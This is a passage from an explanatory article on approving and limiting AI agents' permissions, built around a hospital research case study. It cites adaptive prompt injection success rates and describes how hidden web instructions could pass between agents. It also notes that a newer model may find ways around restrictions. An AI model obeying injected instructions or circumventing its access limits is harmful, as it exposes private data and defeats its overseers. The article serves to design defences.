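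An average success rate hides weaknesses in automated approval because attackers don't send typical requests. Anthropic reported that in one prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The test measured the agent's own resistance, not an approval filter's, but anyone who can keep trying has the same advantage against a filter.

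Software may also lack the facts that a decision depends on. For example, a command to copy a table looks the same whether or not the partner has agreed to it. People may also be unable to find out why a model allowed something, or to change its decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examined five commercial agents, found that the commercial products tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users couldn't always control those guardrails. Few of the research systems let people edit or withdraw a permission they had already given. A team choosing a product should look for a page that lists every current permission and lets users remove each one.

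It seems reasonable to let software approve actions that stay within a tested boundary and that the team can undo. A person should decide on anything irreversible and anything that reaches people outside the project. A person should also decide on any change to permissions, because the other controls can't reliably limit a model that can approve its own wider access.

### A health team's request

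Suppose a hospital research team wants an agent to find out which facts known at admission predict that a patient will return within 30 days. The team asks for permission for the agent to access 50,000 patient records, search the web for methods, and change analysis code that several groups share.

Each part sounds modest, but one agent with all of them would combine private data, untrusted material and a way to send things out. The approvers could refuse. A better answer is to split the work:

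- A records agent runs inside the custodian's trusted research environment on a local model. It reads 14 columns of the 50,000 de-identified records, runs reviewed programs and produces tables. It has no internet connection.
- A web agent searches for published methods and saves notes. It has no patient data and no access to the repository. A researcher chooses its search topics from the study plan, never from individual records.
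- A code agent edits a branch of the shared repository and tests its work on 500 invented patients. It can propose changes but cannot merge them, and it has no internet connection.

The remaining risk is in what the agents pass to one another. Hidden instructions on a web page could end up in the notes and influence the code agent's program, which later runs on real records. A researcher therefore reads the notes before the code agent gets them, and a colleague who understands the analysis reviews the program before it enters the secure environment. If both miss something, the records agent still can't send data anywhere, and staff check its tables before release. A faulty program could still ruin the analysis, so someone should work out a few of the results independently.

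The split slows repairs because the code agent can't look at a real record that makes the program fail. Each round of repairs may take a day. For a quick exploratory analysis, the team might sensibly drop the web agent and read the papers itself.

Splitting the agents also makes approval easier. The custodian can focus on the records agent, and the owner of the shared repository can focus on the code agent. The ethics board doesn't need to meet again unless the plan departs from the study it approved. Approvers have very little to decide about the web agent, because it can't reach anything private.

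### The one-page record

The approvers need to sign the same description. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion piece in SC Media, gives a good reason to include technical details in it. Suppose a company that ran tests for several customers learns three months later that it had misconfigured one environment. Without those details, it may be unable to tell each customer whether their runs used that environment. This is close to what happened at Irregular, which traced its customers' separate disclosures in 2026 to one issue in a single test scenario. The piece argues that every evaluation should leave a record of the version that ran, the configuration, who approved it and what changed.

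For the health team, a page is enough.

| Field | Entry | What enforces or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find which facts known at admission predict a return to hospital within 30 days | The custodian compares the tables with this question. Software can't |
| Scope | Records agent: 14 named columns of 50,000 records. Web agent: public pages and one notes folder. Code agent: its own branch and 500 invented patients | A separate account for each agent, which the security team tests before the first run |
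| Forbidden actions | Trying to identify a patient, filling in forms on websites, merging code, starting other agents | Credentials rule out merging, a gateway blocks web forms, and the harness refuses new agents. Only instructions and log reviews cover identification |
| Expiry | 30 days after the first run, or at any change of model or settings | Access tokens stop working |
| Limits | 300 tool calls and four hours per run, $100 in total, 20 tables for release | The harness counts calls, time and money. Output staff count tables |
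| Stop authority | Anyone on the team, the custodian or the security team may stop any agent. The lead can't restart one alone | A practice stop before the first run |
| Restore point | The code and workspace as they were before each run, in an account that no agent can use | A colleague restores one copy in the first week |
| Reporting contacts | The incident contact, a deputy and the custodian's urgent telephone number | A test call |
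| Model and settings | The exact version of each model, its instructions and the date of its configuration | The harness writes them to the log at every start |
| Approvers | The lead for need, the custodian for the records, the security team for accounts and networks, the repository's owner for the code | Each signs for one role only, with the date. The ethics board's existing approval goes with the record |

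The right-hand column is the most useful part because it shows which entries nobody can enforce. For example, no software prevents the records agent from trying to identify a patient, so the custodian has to decide whether de-identification and log reviews are enough protection. The limit of 20 tables is also practical, because it leaves the staff who check for disclosure only 190 pairs to compare, which one person can manage.

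A record like this can turn into paperwork that people copy from the last project. An easy precaution is to have each approver add one sentence on what would have made them refuse, because an approver who can't think of anything probably hasn't examined the request closely.

### When the model changes

On day 12, the provider replaces the model used by the web and code agents with a new version. According to the record, both agents' approvals lapse. The records agent can continue because the local model in the secure environment stays the same.

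The old approval relied partly on how the old model behaved. A new version that is better at everything may also be better at finding ways around restrictions, which is a reason to review access again even if the team finds this excessive.

A small team can't re-establish good behaviour by testing alone. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well, equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate *p* that a clean set of tests leaves plausible:

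*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Thirty clean runs therefore leave open a rate of almost 10%, and getting down to 1% takes about 300.

Checking the enforced limits is much quicker. Someone tries to merge using the code agent's credential, tries to reach the internet from its sandbox, and confirms that the stop works. These results don't depend on which model is running, as long as the new version has no new tools, which the security team should check. The web and code agents have no patient data, and a person reviews what they produce, so these checks and a few ordinary tasks would be enough to renew the approval the same day.

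The custodian should expect more before a new model goes into the secure environment, because the agent can see private records there and no setting prevents it from trying to identify someone. The team should also know whether the provider lets customers stay on a chosen version before building a month's work on the model.

### When the team wants more access

On day 18, in the records agent's tables, patients from poorer areas appear to return more often. The lead asks to add postcodes to the 14 columns and to let the records agent download a public deprivation index, which rates how poor each area is. She points out that the custodian has approved the project and the web agent already has permission to use the internet.

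Neither point covers the request. The custodian approved 14 columns, and a postcode combined with an age and an admission date could identify a patient. The web agent's permission is acceptable because that agent has no patient data. Giving the records agent the same connection would combine patient data with web access, which the team had deliberately kept separate.

The purpose hasn't changed, though, and the scientific reason is good. The custodian can probably meet the need with far less access. A researcher downloads the index, and the custodian's staff use the postcodes to match it to the records. They return one new column that places each patient's area in one of ten groups from poorest to richest. The records agent gets no postcodes and no internet access. The security team has little to decide, but the custodian still has to consider whether the new column makes anyone easier to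 identify. If the study plan didn't mention poverty, the ethics board may also need to know about the addition.

Requests made midway through a project are hard to refuse because the team has already invested in the work, and each addition looks small compared with the access it already has. The custodian can correct for this by reading the amended record, with all 15 columns, as if it were a first application and asking whether she would have signed it. The amendment gets its own date and signatures and leaves the old entry legible, so that anyone investigating a later problem can see what the agent was allowed to read on day 17. It keeps the original expiry date, so the team has 12 days of access left.
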